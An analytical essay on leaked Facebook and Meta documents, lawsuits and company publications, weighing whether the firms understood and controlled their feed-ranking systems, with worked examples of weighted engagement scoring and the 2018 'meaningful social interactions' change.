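# What leaked platform documents show about whether firms understood and steered their ranking systems

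## The dispute, and how a feed ranks posts

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) give each user a feed, a stream of posts ordered by software. This software, called the ranking system, scores the posts a user could see and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Since 2021, leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own publications have revealed internal records of how these systems work and what staff and executives knew about their effects. The best-known leak came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, and The Wall Street Journal began reporting on the documents in September 2021. In the third article of the series, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz wrote that, according to the documents, Facebook is well aware of its product's flaws but often "lacks the will or the ability to address them".

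A company may fail to steer its ranking system because it chooses not to or because it is unable to. Hagey and Horwitz did not choose between these explanations, and their article contains material that supports each. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined to widen a fix that his staff had proposed. In another memo from that year, a data scientist wrote that Facebook's teams had studied a fall in user activity and "never really figured out why metrics declined".

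### Two readings of the same documents

On the owner-control reading, a ranking system does what its owners want, and they have accepted the harms it causes. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School has the most developed theory on this side. She uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order in which firms collect data on people's behaviour to predict and shape it for profit. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* traces this order to Google in 2001. Google already kept logs of what people searched for and used them to improve its search engine. When the dot-com crash brought pressure from investors, it began using the logs to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff calls the data beyond what the service itself needs "behavioral surplus", and the forecasts that firms make from it "prediction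 products". Firms sell these forecasts to advertisers and other companies, while users supply the data. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues similarly that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those measures indicate attention they can sell.

Control matters more to Zuboff's theory than it would to an ordinary complaint about greedy companies. "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet," she writes. In an extract from her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which Outlook Business printed as *All-seeing glass eye*, she describes this technology as a vast digital apparatus that monitors, computes and modifies human behaviour. In the CoinDesk interview *Radical Indifference*, she said that sellers in the markets she describes compete on certainty. If a firm cannot tell what its own ranking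 will do to people, it has less control than the theory requires.

The dispute is also political. Zuboff regards appeals to technological necessity as misdirection. When Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, explained that search engines retain users' data for some time, she replied that surveillance capitalism retains it, not search engines. By the same logic, an executive who blames "the algorithm" is hiding a business decision. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) made a broader claim, attributing to five technology giants "oligopolistic control" over most digital information and communication spaces. But that is partly a claim about market power, and a company can dominate a market while misjudging its own product. It can also be good at forecasting clicks and have little idea how a change in ranking will affect election campaigns.

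On the partial-loss-of-control reading, owners set the goal but cannot reliably predict, explain or correct what the system does in pursuing it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued for something close to this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He concedes that the extent of engineers' control over the effects of ranking is debatable, but he thinks they have "very little". He compares the system to a road network, where an extra road can slow the traffic. Users and publishers adapt to the design, the designers adapt to them, and the engineers have only a few controls to adjust. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how its 2018 ranking change might backfire. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin went through 37 of the leaked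 files for the news site Gizmodo. Their sweeping summary, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, was that employees saw ranking as too complex ever to get the job done right.

The two readings overlap. Both accept that owners choose the goal, and neither rules out that a company could switch ranking off. They disagree about whether the harms were predictable from the goal and whether anyone had a remedy that worked. Narayanan's own explanation blurs the distinction further. He thinks Facebook's engineers left themselves few controls because they wanted to stay neutral between kinds of content and trusted the data over their own judgement. A defender of owner control can answer that limiting their own control was also a decision. Companies may well have firm control over some parts of a ranking system but not others, which is a reason to examine the parts separately.

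### From a thousand posts to an ordered feed

Facebook (2021) described the process fairly fully in an engineering article that January. When a user opens the app, the system first gathers every post that friends, groups and followed pages have shared since the last visit, plus older posts the user has not yet seen and posts that have since started a conversation among friends. On average that came to more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500. Platforms that recommend posts from strangers start from a far larger pool, but they too narrow it to a few hundred before running the calculations that need more computing power. A post cut at this stage never gets a full score, even if it might have scored well.

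For each remaining post, machine-learning models estimate the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking, commenting on or sharing it. The industry calls these actions, together with time spent, "engagement". Meta, Facebook's parent company, says on its transparency site that the feed uses over 100 prediction models. They draw on thousands of signals, from how often the user interacts with a given friend to the phone's battery level. Some of the models predict survey answers instead of actions, such as whether the user would say the post was worth their time.

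The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight, the number of points that the company gives to that action, and adds up the results. If the platform judges that a post is probably harmful or of poor quality, it may also apply a demotion, a reduction of the score that is meant to show the post to fewer people without removing it. Finally the system sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments for variety, so that a user does not get a run of videos or five posts from one group. In simplified form:

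**score = demotion factor × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)**

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the weight on that action. The demotion factor is 1 for an ordinary post and between 0 and 1 for a demoted one.

The sum at the core of this formula is common across the industry. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same sequence at LinkedIn, where the system retrieves posts, predicts each action, combines the predictions by weights, and then applies further business rules. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same weighted sum at Instagram, but Instagram's system also multiplies some groups of terms together, and some of its demotions subtract a penalty from the score instead of scaling it down. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham,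 Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms or adjustments that depend on context.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose a platform gives 1 point for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a reshare, and a user could see two posts, a friend's photo of a dog and an attack on a politician.

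| Action | Weight | Dog photo: probability | Dog photo: points | Political post: probability | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Reshare | 20 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.60** | | **1.45** |

The political post wins easily, although the user is six times as likely to like the dog. (The probabilities are generous. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

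Staff could reverse this order without changing the prediction models. If they cut the weights on comments and reshares to 2, the dog photo scores 0.35 and the political post 0.27. They could also keep the weights and demote the political post by multiplying its score by 0.4, which lowers it to 0.58, just below the dog photo. Multiplying by 0.5 would leave it at 0.725, still above the dog photo.

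Suppose the publisher of the political post learns to write in a way that draws more comments, and the predicted probability of a comment on its next post rises from 0.08 to 0.12. The sum becomes 1.85, and even with the factor of 0.4 the score is 0.74, which puts the political post back on top. This example gives some support to both readings of the leaked documents, because the company chose every weight and every demotion, but the ranking changed without anyone at the company changing anything.

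### What people set and what the model learns

Company staff choose the ranking system's goals, the actions its models predict, the points each action earns, the data the models train on, and the kinds of post to demote. The models learn from records of past behaviour how likely a given user is to react to a given post. If the data show that a particular person prefers cooking videos in the evening, a model can find that pattern without anyone writing a rule for it, and staff may never know that it did.

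The split between the hand-set and learned parts of ranking systems has changed over time. In 2010, by Narayanan's account, Facebook used a formula called EdgeRank, in which engineers set by hand how much a photo counted compared with text. Machine learning later replaced it. When Facebook adopted its measure of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in 2018, people still set the points for each kind of interaction, but models worked out which kinds of post would earn them. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the code that X released in January 2026 replaces hand-made features with a single learned model. LinkedIn trains its ranking model on three weeks of data and then updates it daily, so the learned part changes without anyone deciding on each change.

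At Instagram, even the weights are no longer simply set by hand. Chen and colleagues describe tuning them by Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings on live traffic and uses the results to choose the next ones to try. The search aims to improve a few main measures of success, which staff choose. The same engineers write that adding a new term to the formula is a configuration change that they can ship in hours and reverse just as fast, which counts against the view that the owners cannot steer the system. They also note that, because the weights are tuned jointly, a new term disturbs the setting of every other one, so the effects of a quick change can be hard to foresee.

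For the same reason, code alone cannot show how a feed behaves. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says X's published code lacks information on the training data and the final model. The scoring formula is also only one part of a platform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* lists models that suggest accounts to follow, models that score posts for toxicity, and hand-written business rules, all of which affect who sees what. Account suggestions change whom people follow, which in turn affects the main ranking.

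"Goal", too, can mean several things, and arguments about what a platform "maximises" often slide between them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- The topline objective is what the whole company or a team aims for, such as revenue or the number of daily users.
- The holdback objective is what a team's features achieved over six to twelve months, compared with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who did not receive them.
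- The launch objective is what staff look at in a short experiment, usually of one or two weeks, when they decide whether to release a change.
- The value-function objective is the weighted sum itself, the only one of the four that the software calculates when it ranks a post.

An executive can sincerely want happier users while the ranking formula gives posts points for comments. Cunningham and colleagues add that it is hard to work out which weights would best serve even a simple commercial goal like keeping users over the long run. Testing the weights would take many large, slow experiments, and unseen differences between users bias estimates from ordinary usage data. The profession has no agreed best practice.

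Companies usually close the gap with an A/B test, in which they give a changed version of the product to a randomly chosen group of users and leave the rest on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is good evidence that the change caused it.

### Five questions for each case

Whether "Facebook controls its algorithm" is too broad a question for any single memo to answer. The records become easier to judge when each episode faces the same five narrower questions:

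1. Was the effect foreseen? A warning before launch points to an accepted cost, while surprise afterwards points to a limit on prediction.
2. Was it measured? A company may suspect a harm for years without producing a number for it, and sometimes the choice not to measure is itself on record.
3. Did a means of changing it exist, such as a weight to lower or a demotion to apply?
4. Did that means work when used? As in the invented example, a demotion can be too weak, or publishers can adapt to it.
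5. Who decided whether to use it? An engineer, a product team and a chief executive answer to different pressures.

The questions help avoid the common mistake of assuming that a firm could not correct a harm because it did not. Users can't tell from their feed whether a harm persists because nobody noticed it, because staff noticed it but had no remedy, because they tried a remedy that failed, or because an executive rejected a remedy that had worked in tests.

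Facebook's ranking system boosted posts that it predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests found that reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped to limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff on the integrity team, whose job was to reduce misinformation and other harmful content, then proposed extending it. According to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, Zuckerberg did not want to pursue the extension if it reduced engagement. He decided against it, and the record gives no sign that Facebook was unable to make the wider change. Its effect remains unknown because Facebook did not make it then. Facebook's teams also tried to explain a fall in user activity, but they found only a likely partial cause, the spread of video and other professionally made content.

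The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Changing a ranking weight overnight shows that a company can adjust the system, but it doesn't show whether the company knew what effect the change would have.

### Main disclosures, 2021 to 2026

The list below covers the main releases of documents, research and code about ranking. Reports of faults, leaks from TikTok and evidence from lawsuits came out during the same years.

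- January 2021: Facebook publishes its engineering account of News Feed ranking, including the weighted sum.
- September 2021: The Wall Street Journal begins its series on internal Facebook documents.
- October 2021: Haugen testifies before the US Senate, and a wider group of news outlets reports on the documents, which became known as the Facebook Papers. Michigan Public's *The Facebook Papers* carries a summary by the broadcaster NPR.
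- Also in 2021: researchers publish an audit of Twitter's timeline. It measures amplification, the extra reach that a post gets in a ranked feed compared with a chronological one, for elected politicians.
- 2022: Gizmodo starts releasing the Facebook Papers to the public in batches. The second batch, of 37 files, deals with ranking.
- 31 March 2023: Twitter publishes much of its recommendation code. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, points to an accompanying file that gives the relative points for likes, replies and retweets, but finds key parameters and the trained models' weights missing.
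- 20 January 2026: X, as Twitter is now called, releases the code of its new feed, built around a model derived from Grok, the language model of its parent company, xAI.
- October 2026: Meta engineers publish their account of how Instagram scores posts and tunes its weights.

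## What memos, court exhibits and testimony can prove

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking comes from documents that one employee, Frances Haugen, photographed. Haugen, her lawyers, journalists and a review committee then each decided what to pass on, and those decisions affect what the documents can prove.

### How Haugen's documents reached the public

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on civic misinformation. She told Horwitz in a later conversation that she had contacted him on the day Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team (Hendrix, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*). In Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021), her lawyers said she collected the documents by browsing Workplace, the company's internal social network, and photographing them with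 her phone. They added that most, if not all, of the documents were open to a large part of the staff. If so, the collection favours what employees discussed widely over what a few executives settled in private. There are exceptions, such as a slideshow Horwitz mentioned that Instagram's leaders had presented to Zuckerberg.

Haugen finished her search in a rush, because she had moved to Puerto Rico, found that company rules did not let her work from there, and had about three weeks left in the job. Horwitz flew out to join her. The Journal's standards did not let him ask for particular documents, but she learned from his questions what the public would want to know, and he said on stage that he had been pushing her. She went well beyond the files she needed for her own job. Even so, she felt in her last months at the company that they did not yet have an adequate picture of it. The papers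 are therefore not a random sample, and they contain so much about harm partly because she was looking for it.

Haugen allowed the Journal to publish the documents in full, but the paper declined. She also disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies. On 7 October 2021, according to Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*, she offered redacted copies to a group of American journalists that grew to include 17 outlets besides the Journal. A parallel group worked in Europe, and both planned to publish on 25 October. Some reporters also had sources beyond the redacted files, so their stories may rest on context that a reader of those files does not have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) carried a Washington Post article whose reporters had obtained further documents and interviewed dozens of current and former employees. Horwitz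 could call former employees and tell them he had already seen their work.

Gizmodo got its copies through a Senate subcommittee. *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021) promised to release as many as possible after outside experts had reviewed them to protect people's privacy and avoid giving criminals and spies a guide to Facebook's defences. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the whole collection at more than 1,300 documents, but the entries in its release log, the last from June 2023, add up to only 180. Gizmodo's index has parts 2, 4 and 5 of "The Meaningful Social Interactions Metric Revisited", a series of staff notes relevant to ranking, but not parts 1 or 3.

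Harvard has a second public collection. In November 2021 the university's Public Interest Tech Lab anonymously received roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents of Haugen material. In October 2023 it opened them to registered users as a searchable archive, FBarchive. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, the lab kept the names of top executives and removed those of people outside top management, such as engineers. Readers can therefore see when a top executive took part in a discussion, but they can't tell whether an unnamed critic ran the project or had never worked on it.

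### Posts by people outside the decision

In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity team told the journalist Casey Newton that most of the "papers" were really posts and comment threads. Anyone at Facebook could post about anything, whether or not they knew the background. According to the former employee, much of the "internal debate" in the press came from people who were putting off their real work. Most of them had no part in the decision and had come across an announcement in their Workplace feed, which software also sorted for engagement. Without names and job titles, outsiders could not tell which posts to believe, and the former employee thought reporters had underestimated this problem. The former employee still considered the documents newsworthy and wanted reporters to add context.

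The objection is strong against comments but weaker against much of the other material in the collection. The Post's reporters described a mix of presentations, research studies, discussion threads and strategy memos. Gizmodo's index includes titles such as "MSI Metric Changes for 2020 H1" and "Max Reshare Depth Experiment", which look like working records of changes and tests. An experiment's numbers do not depend on the rank of whoever posted them, although the interpretation might.

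Comments can also be evidence, but of something narrower. New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023) quotes a thread in which Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, asked staff what was slowing them down. One worker replied that something always had to fail, often spectacularly, before anyone took an interest in fixing it. The post drew nearly 900 likes, which is decent evidence of a shared grievance but not of any particular ranking decision. Sophie Zhang's 2020 exit memo is a better kind of document because readers know her name and job, so they can judge what she was in a position to see. Zhang, a data scientist, wrote nearly 7,000 words about her own work against government-backed manipulation and the company's refusal to give her more support.

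### Comparing the kinds of source

The five questions are about knowledge (did the company foresee or measure the effect?), ability (did it have a remedy that worked?) and intention (who decided, and why?). A source can be strong evidence about one of these and weak evidence about the others.

| Source | Knowledge | Ability | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal posts and memos | Good for what the writer knew at the time, weaker for what executives knew | Good where staff report a test or a launched change | Often a guess, unless a decision-maker wrote the text |
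| Exhibits chosen by opposing lawyers | Strong where sender and recipient are both named | Patchy, because lawyers pick what helps their case | Strong where an executive gave reasons at the time |
| Sworn testimony | Good for what the witness saw or heard | Depends on the witness's access to the system | Direct but self-interested on the witness's own motives, second-hand on anyone else's |
| Anonymous insiders | Useful for context, hard to check | Hard to check without knowing the person's job | Mostly opinion |
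| The firm's own publications | Limited to what the firm chose to release | Strong on how the system works and how staff change it | The official aim only |

Newton's source belongs in the fourth row. Readers know no more about that person's standing than about the Workplace commenters', and must trust Newton's judgement.

Lawsuits bring out material that Haugen did not collect, such as private emails and chats. An early set came from a suit by the company Six4Three against Facebook. The sealed exhibits that leaked in 2019 ran to about 7,000 pages, about 4,000 of them internal communications, according to the Zuckerberg Files, an archive of material on Facebook's founder. An email between two named executives answers much of Platformer's objection because it establishes who knew. But each side's lawyers choose what the jury sees, and they can argue over a document even when nobody disputes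 its wording.

When the trial of Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta opened in July 2026, the state's lawyer showed the jury a 2017 document in which product managers described notifications, infinite scroll and similar features as "inherently at odds with well-being". The managers had also called for a public warning, which he said never came. *Meta disregarded its own research on teen harm, Tennessee tells jury* (The Business Times) reports Meta's lawyer's answer that documents like this prove the company looks for problems so that it can address them. In New Mexico, a Meta expert made a similar argument about critical internal audits (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Witness Says Spotty Audits Show Commitment To Safety*). In making this defence, Meta concedes that it knew a good deal, but a jury needs other documents to determine what the company did next.

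Depositions, in which witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath before trial, can change how an exhibit reads. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on the internal chats of Thomas Wynter, a senior user-experience researcher at Meta. In 2023 he wrote that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement". In another chat he said he felt as if he were in a tobacco company strategy meeting. Asked about the tobacco remark in his deposition, he struggled, then said he had probably been trying to "guilt my manager" into giving him engineers. That may be true, since staff do exaggerate to get resources, but witnesses also retreat from things they wish they had not written. The day after the jury saw these chats, according to MLex (2026), a Meta executive testified that Instagram's algorithm was not tuned to maximise time spent. That testimony and Wynter's remark about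 engagement could both technically be true, since engagement also covers likes, comments and shares.

Sworn testimony also supports both readings. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in a case that four states brought. He said the culture Zuckerberg had created made it practically impossible to deliver safety and wellbeing features, and that only Zuckerberg could have changed things. Clough's *Meta Doesn't Understand Its Own Algorithms, Ex-VP Testifies* (2026) reports that a former vice president told a California jury that even Meta's own experts don't understand how its algorithms work. An oath deters lying, but it doesn't add to what a witness was able to observe. Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and, as AP reported, returned as a contractor from 2019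 to 2021. He can describe the culture at first hand, but his view of what Zuckerberg could have done is a judgement. The two witnesses need not contradict each other, because a chief executive can set a company's priorities without understanding its models.

The same goes for experts who interpret documents they did not write. Narayanan, who thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of ranking, testified as an expert in New Mexico. MLex's *For Meta, 'meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court* reports him saying that Meta had used the term "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement, and that this misled users. These views are compatible, because a company can choose and mislabel a measure and still misjudge the effects of rewarding it.

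Company publications are the best source on whether a firm was able to change its ranking system. Instagram's engineers were describing their own tools when they wrote that they could ship a new scoring term within hours. But the company still decides what to release. MLex (2026) reported that Bryce Bartlett, Meta's vice president for analytics and research, told the Tennessee jury that Meta funds outside studies of young people's wellbeing and has given data to researchers at Oxford. Even excellent studies of this kind cannot replace internal records of a decision.

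### The cherry-picking defence

Meta has long complained that its critics cherry-pick from its documents. In October 2021 a Facebook executive suggested that the news outlets' agreement on a publication date could amount to an "orchestrated 'gotcha' campaign". In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that he had seen during a famous leak how such research gets "misinterpreted and misrepresented".

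The complaint has some force, because Haugen selected her documents and lawyers select theirs. Nobody can tell from her papers how often Facebook acted on a warning, since she had less reason to photograph the warnings that staff dealt with quietly. But selection is much less of a problem for a claim that a named executive turned down a particular proposal. To rebut that claim, Meta would have to supply the missing context, which it holds. If the company kept all its research internal, as the analyst recommended, outsiders could not tell an accurate reading from a misreading.

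Former staff also accuse Meta of limiting what its internal records show. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in written answers that the company erased data from interviews about sexual harm to a child under 13. Béjar testified in Tennessee that Meta withheld the key findings of one of its largest studies from its own employees, according to MLex. *'Addiction' Became A 'Dirty Word' At Instagram, Jury Hears* (Clough, 2026) reports a former executive's testimony that "addiction" went from an openly researched topic to a taboo between his two periods at the company. These are critics' allegations, and Meta rejects the states' claims. If the allegations are true, the absence of a warning in the files does not mean that nobody knew, and recent files may be less candid than the ones Haugen photographed.

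There is a good reply to the charge that the papers only record grumbling. Dissent counts as the company's knowledge once it has reached someone with the power to act and a decision has followed. On this test a passer-by's comment proves little, however quotable it is. The April 2020 memo on Zuckerberg's refusal to widen a ranking fix passes easily. So does an episode in Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, if the witness is right. She had overseen responsible innovation at Meta, and testified that Zuckerberg brushed aside her concerns about the harm that cosmetic-surgery image filters do to teenagers. (She also said that employees generally mean well on safety.)

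An executive may still have had grounds to think the dissenter was wrong. Meta has argued this even about very senior critics. Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told* reports that a vice president attributed criticisms that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, made of the company's data handling to a lack of understanding. If that explanation is true, one of the most powerful people at Meta did not understand how it handled data, which supports the case for partial loss of control.

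Motive is harder to establish than knowledge. Haugen and Horwitz, who knew the papers better than almost anyone, disagreed about Facebook's motives. Michigan Public reported Haugen's allegation that the company's leaders repeatedly and knowingly put image and profit ahead of the public good. In Harvard Gazette's *Reporter details dark inner workings of Facebook* (2021), Horwitz rejected the idea that Zuckerberg was "just trying to get another buck". He thought the company had built something hugely successful without considering its side effects, and noticed the harm very late.

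### One formula, two headlines

Journalists can also use the same document to support either reading. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported in The Washington Post on how Facebook's ranking had weighted emoji reactions. All five of the new reactions, including "love", counted for five times as much as a like, but the headline suggests that Facebook singled out anger. The article mentioned the other reactions near the top, but Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized it for then turning straight to anger and leaving until late the news that Facebook had cut the weight on anger and finally removed it. The Techdirt writer admitted missing the point about the other emojis on a first reading. Other outlets repeated the narrower version, as The Week did in *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

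Techdirt proposed the headline "Facebook weighted new emojis much more than likes, leading to unintended consequences" instead. The Post's headline fits the owner-control reading because it describes a company giving extra weight to anger, while Techdirt's fits the partial-loss-of-control reading, in which engineers set a rule for one purpose and it also had effects they didn't intend.

Techdirt's headline is also slanted. The Post reported that a Facebook staffer had warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and that a colleague had replied, "It's possible." So at least two employees considered the effect possible, and a company can foresee a consequence without intending it. But the staffer's name is redacted, so Platformer's objection applies here too. The exchange does not show that the people who set the weights saw the warning. Oremus, answering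 the criticism, said the bigger story was how "arbitrary initial decisions, set by humans for business reasons" become the status quo. His claim is more careful than either headline, and it shifts the question to what Facebook's ranking staff knew and did in the years between the warning and the final cut.

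## Memos on Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Through 2017, people on Facebook commented, liked and reshared less than before. They also wrote fewer "original broadcast" posts, the company's term for the ordinary paragraphs and photos people posted about their own lives. These posts had been declining for years, and nothing staff tried had stopped the decline. According to memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, the company feared that users might eventually leave altogether. Facebook's teams never fully explained the fall in activity, but the company made one of its biggest ranking changes to reverse it.

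In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that watching video passively was worse for wellbeing than talking to other people, and he predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. The company said less publicly about a drop in comments and posts, which staff discussed in memos and training videos. In one video, an employee explained the change by saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn its users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Republican leaders who complained about the change that June heard a different reason, according to Brad Parscale, who attended the meeting and had run digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He said Facebook told them it was trying to counter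 misinformation.

### A month to choose the points

Facebook's feed team adopted meaningful social interactions (MSI) as its goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the measure ready by the end of the year. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes the work from an internal note dated 21 December, in which staff asked how to decide "what weight should go on a like vs a comment" in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. Many put little value on other people resharing their posts, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also used earlier experiments, in which Facebook had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, to estimate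 how much more people would post after receiving each kind of feedback.

The resulting scale gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. For replies to event invitations, Metz reports 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 or 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Tone didn't matter, so "You people make me sick" qualified. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

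With invented numbers, here is how a couple's engagement photo and an argument about a local politician would fare:

| Interaction | Points each | Engagement photo: number | Engagement photo: points | Political argument: number | Political argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 30 (love) | 150 | 12 (angry) | 60 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 | 120 | 40 | 1,200 |
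| **Total** | | | **390** | | **1,270** |

Nearly seven times as many people reacted to the photo as to the argument, but the argument scores more than three times as many points, almost all of them from comments. Its score also depends on the multipliers for closeness. If everyone in the argument belonged to the same group and had no closer tie, it would still score 635. If they were all strangers, it would score 381, just under the photo's score.

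MSI is a tally of what users have already done, and Facebook used it to judge whether the change was succeeding. The ranking system applies its own weights to predictions of what users will do. Because Facebook organised the feed to raise the tally, the two sets of numbers could match, and Merrill and Oremus report that the ranking, like MSI, treated an emoji reaction as worth five likes. But Facebook also used ranking weights for other purposes, letting the weight on live video go as high as 600 when it wanted people to stream.

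Staff also used MSI to judge products that had little to do with its original purpose. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* lists a test in which a researcher turned off video autoplay, hoping that people would post more. The researcher thought the change might be good for users' wellbeing but would be hard for Facebook to roll out widely, because MSI and long sessions immediately fell.

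A flaw in the metric therefore did more damage than a flaw in one ranking weight, because it also distorted the test of any remedy. If Facebook stopped showing people the political argument in the table, and its forty comments never appeared, MSI would drop by 1,200 points and an experiment would record that as a loss. Facebook's staff noticed the problem at some point. The ranking papers that Cameron and colleagues indexed include a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments towards the metric.

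A better survey might have caught this in 2017. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that Facebook's research looked quite limited, since the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Judging only by the note, that seems right to me. A heated comment can be meaningful to its writer and unpleasant for everyone else who reads it, and a question about giving and receiving feedback covers only the people taking part.

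Facebook's spokeswoman replied that the company had done a "significant amount" of research and had tested the scale on some users three times, at different strengths, before launch. She also denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares.

Before the launch, at least one employee asked whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. In the post, which Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, the employee wanted to "play devil's advocate", and a colleague conceded that this outcome was possible. The question was about emoji reactions, though, and comments were weighted more heavily. No published memo from before the launch contains a similar warning about comments or reshares.

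### Early results and Peretti's email

The change worked by its own measure. In tests in August 2018, it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Accounts conflict on whether people spent less time on Facebook, the sacrifice Zuckerberg had promised. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while Metz cites a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the things that rose during 2018. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but neither article establishes this.

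The same note records that in April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They found they could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a mixture of the two. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. The episode suggests that Facebook's engineers did not foresee the loss of users in India but could correct the system, since within about six months they had found the problem and had a country-by-country remedy.

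Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Publishers were losing readers, as Facebook had warned them they probably would. According to the analytics firm Comscore, traffic in the first half of 2018 fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months.

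That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about which posts were still doing well. He cited BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all those comments were long enough to count as significant, they were worth 480,000 MSI points, or 144,000 if they were all between strangers. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that MSI ranking wasn't rewarding content that produced meaningful interactions, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

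Peretti had an obvious interest in getting BuzzFeed's traffic back, and his company had chosen to publish the post. But Facebook could check his claim against its own data. A November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", reports that the more negative comments a post linking to BuzzFeed had, the more clicks its link received. The author then looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. The author predicted that some publishers would do the right thing while others would pursue profit at the expense of their audience's wellbeing, and concluded that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

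This memo has turned up in public several times, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. In 2026 Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. One of them, which the BBC described as an internal study, is almost certainly the memo that Metz quoted in 2021, because it has the same sentence about the company's mission and the same comparison with feeding users fast food. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* also quotes internal research, cited by Haugen's lawyers, that links negative comments to more traffic, and this may well be the same analysis.

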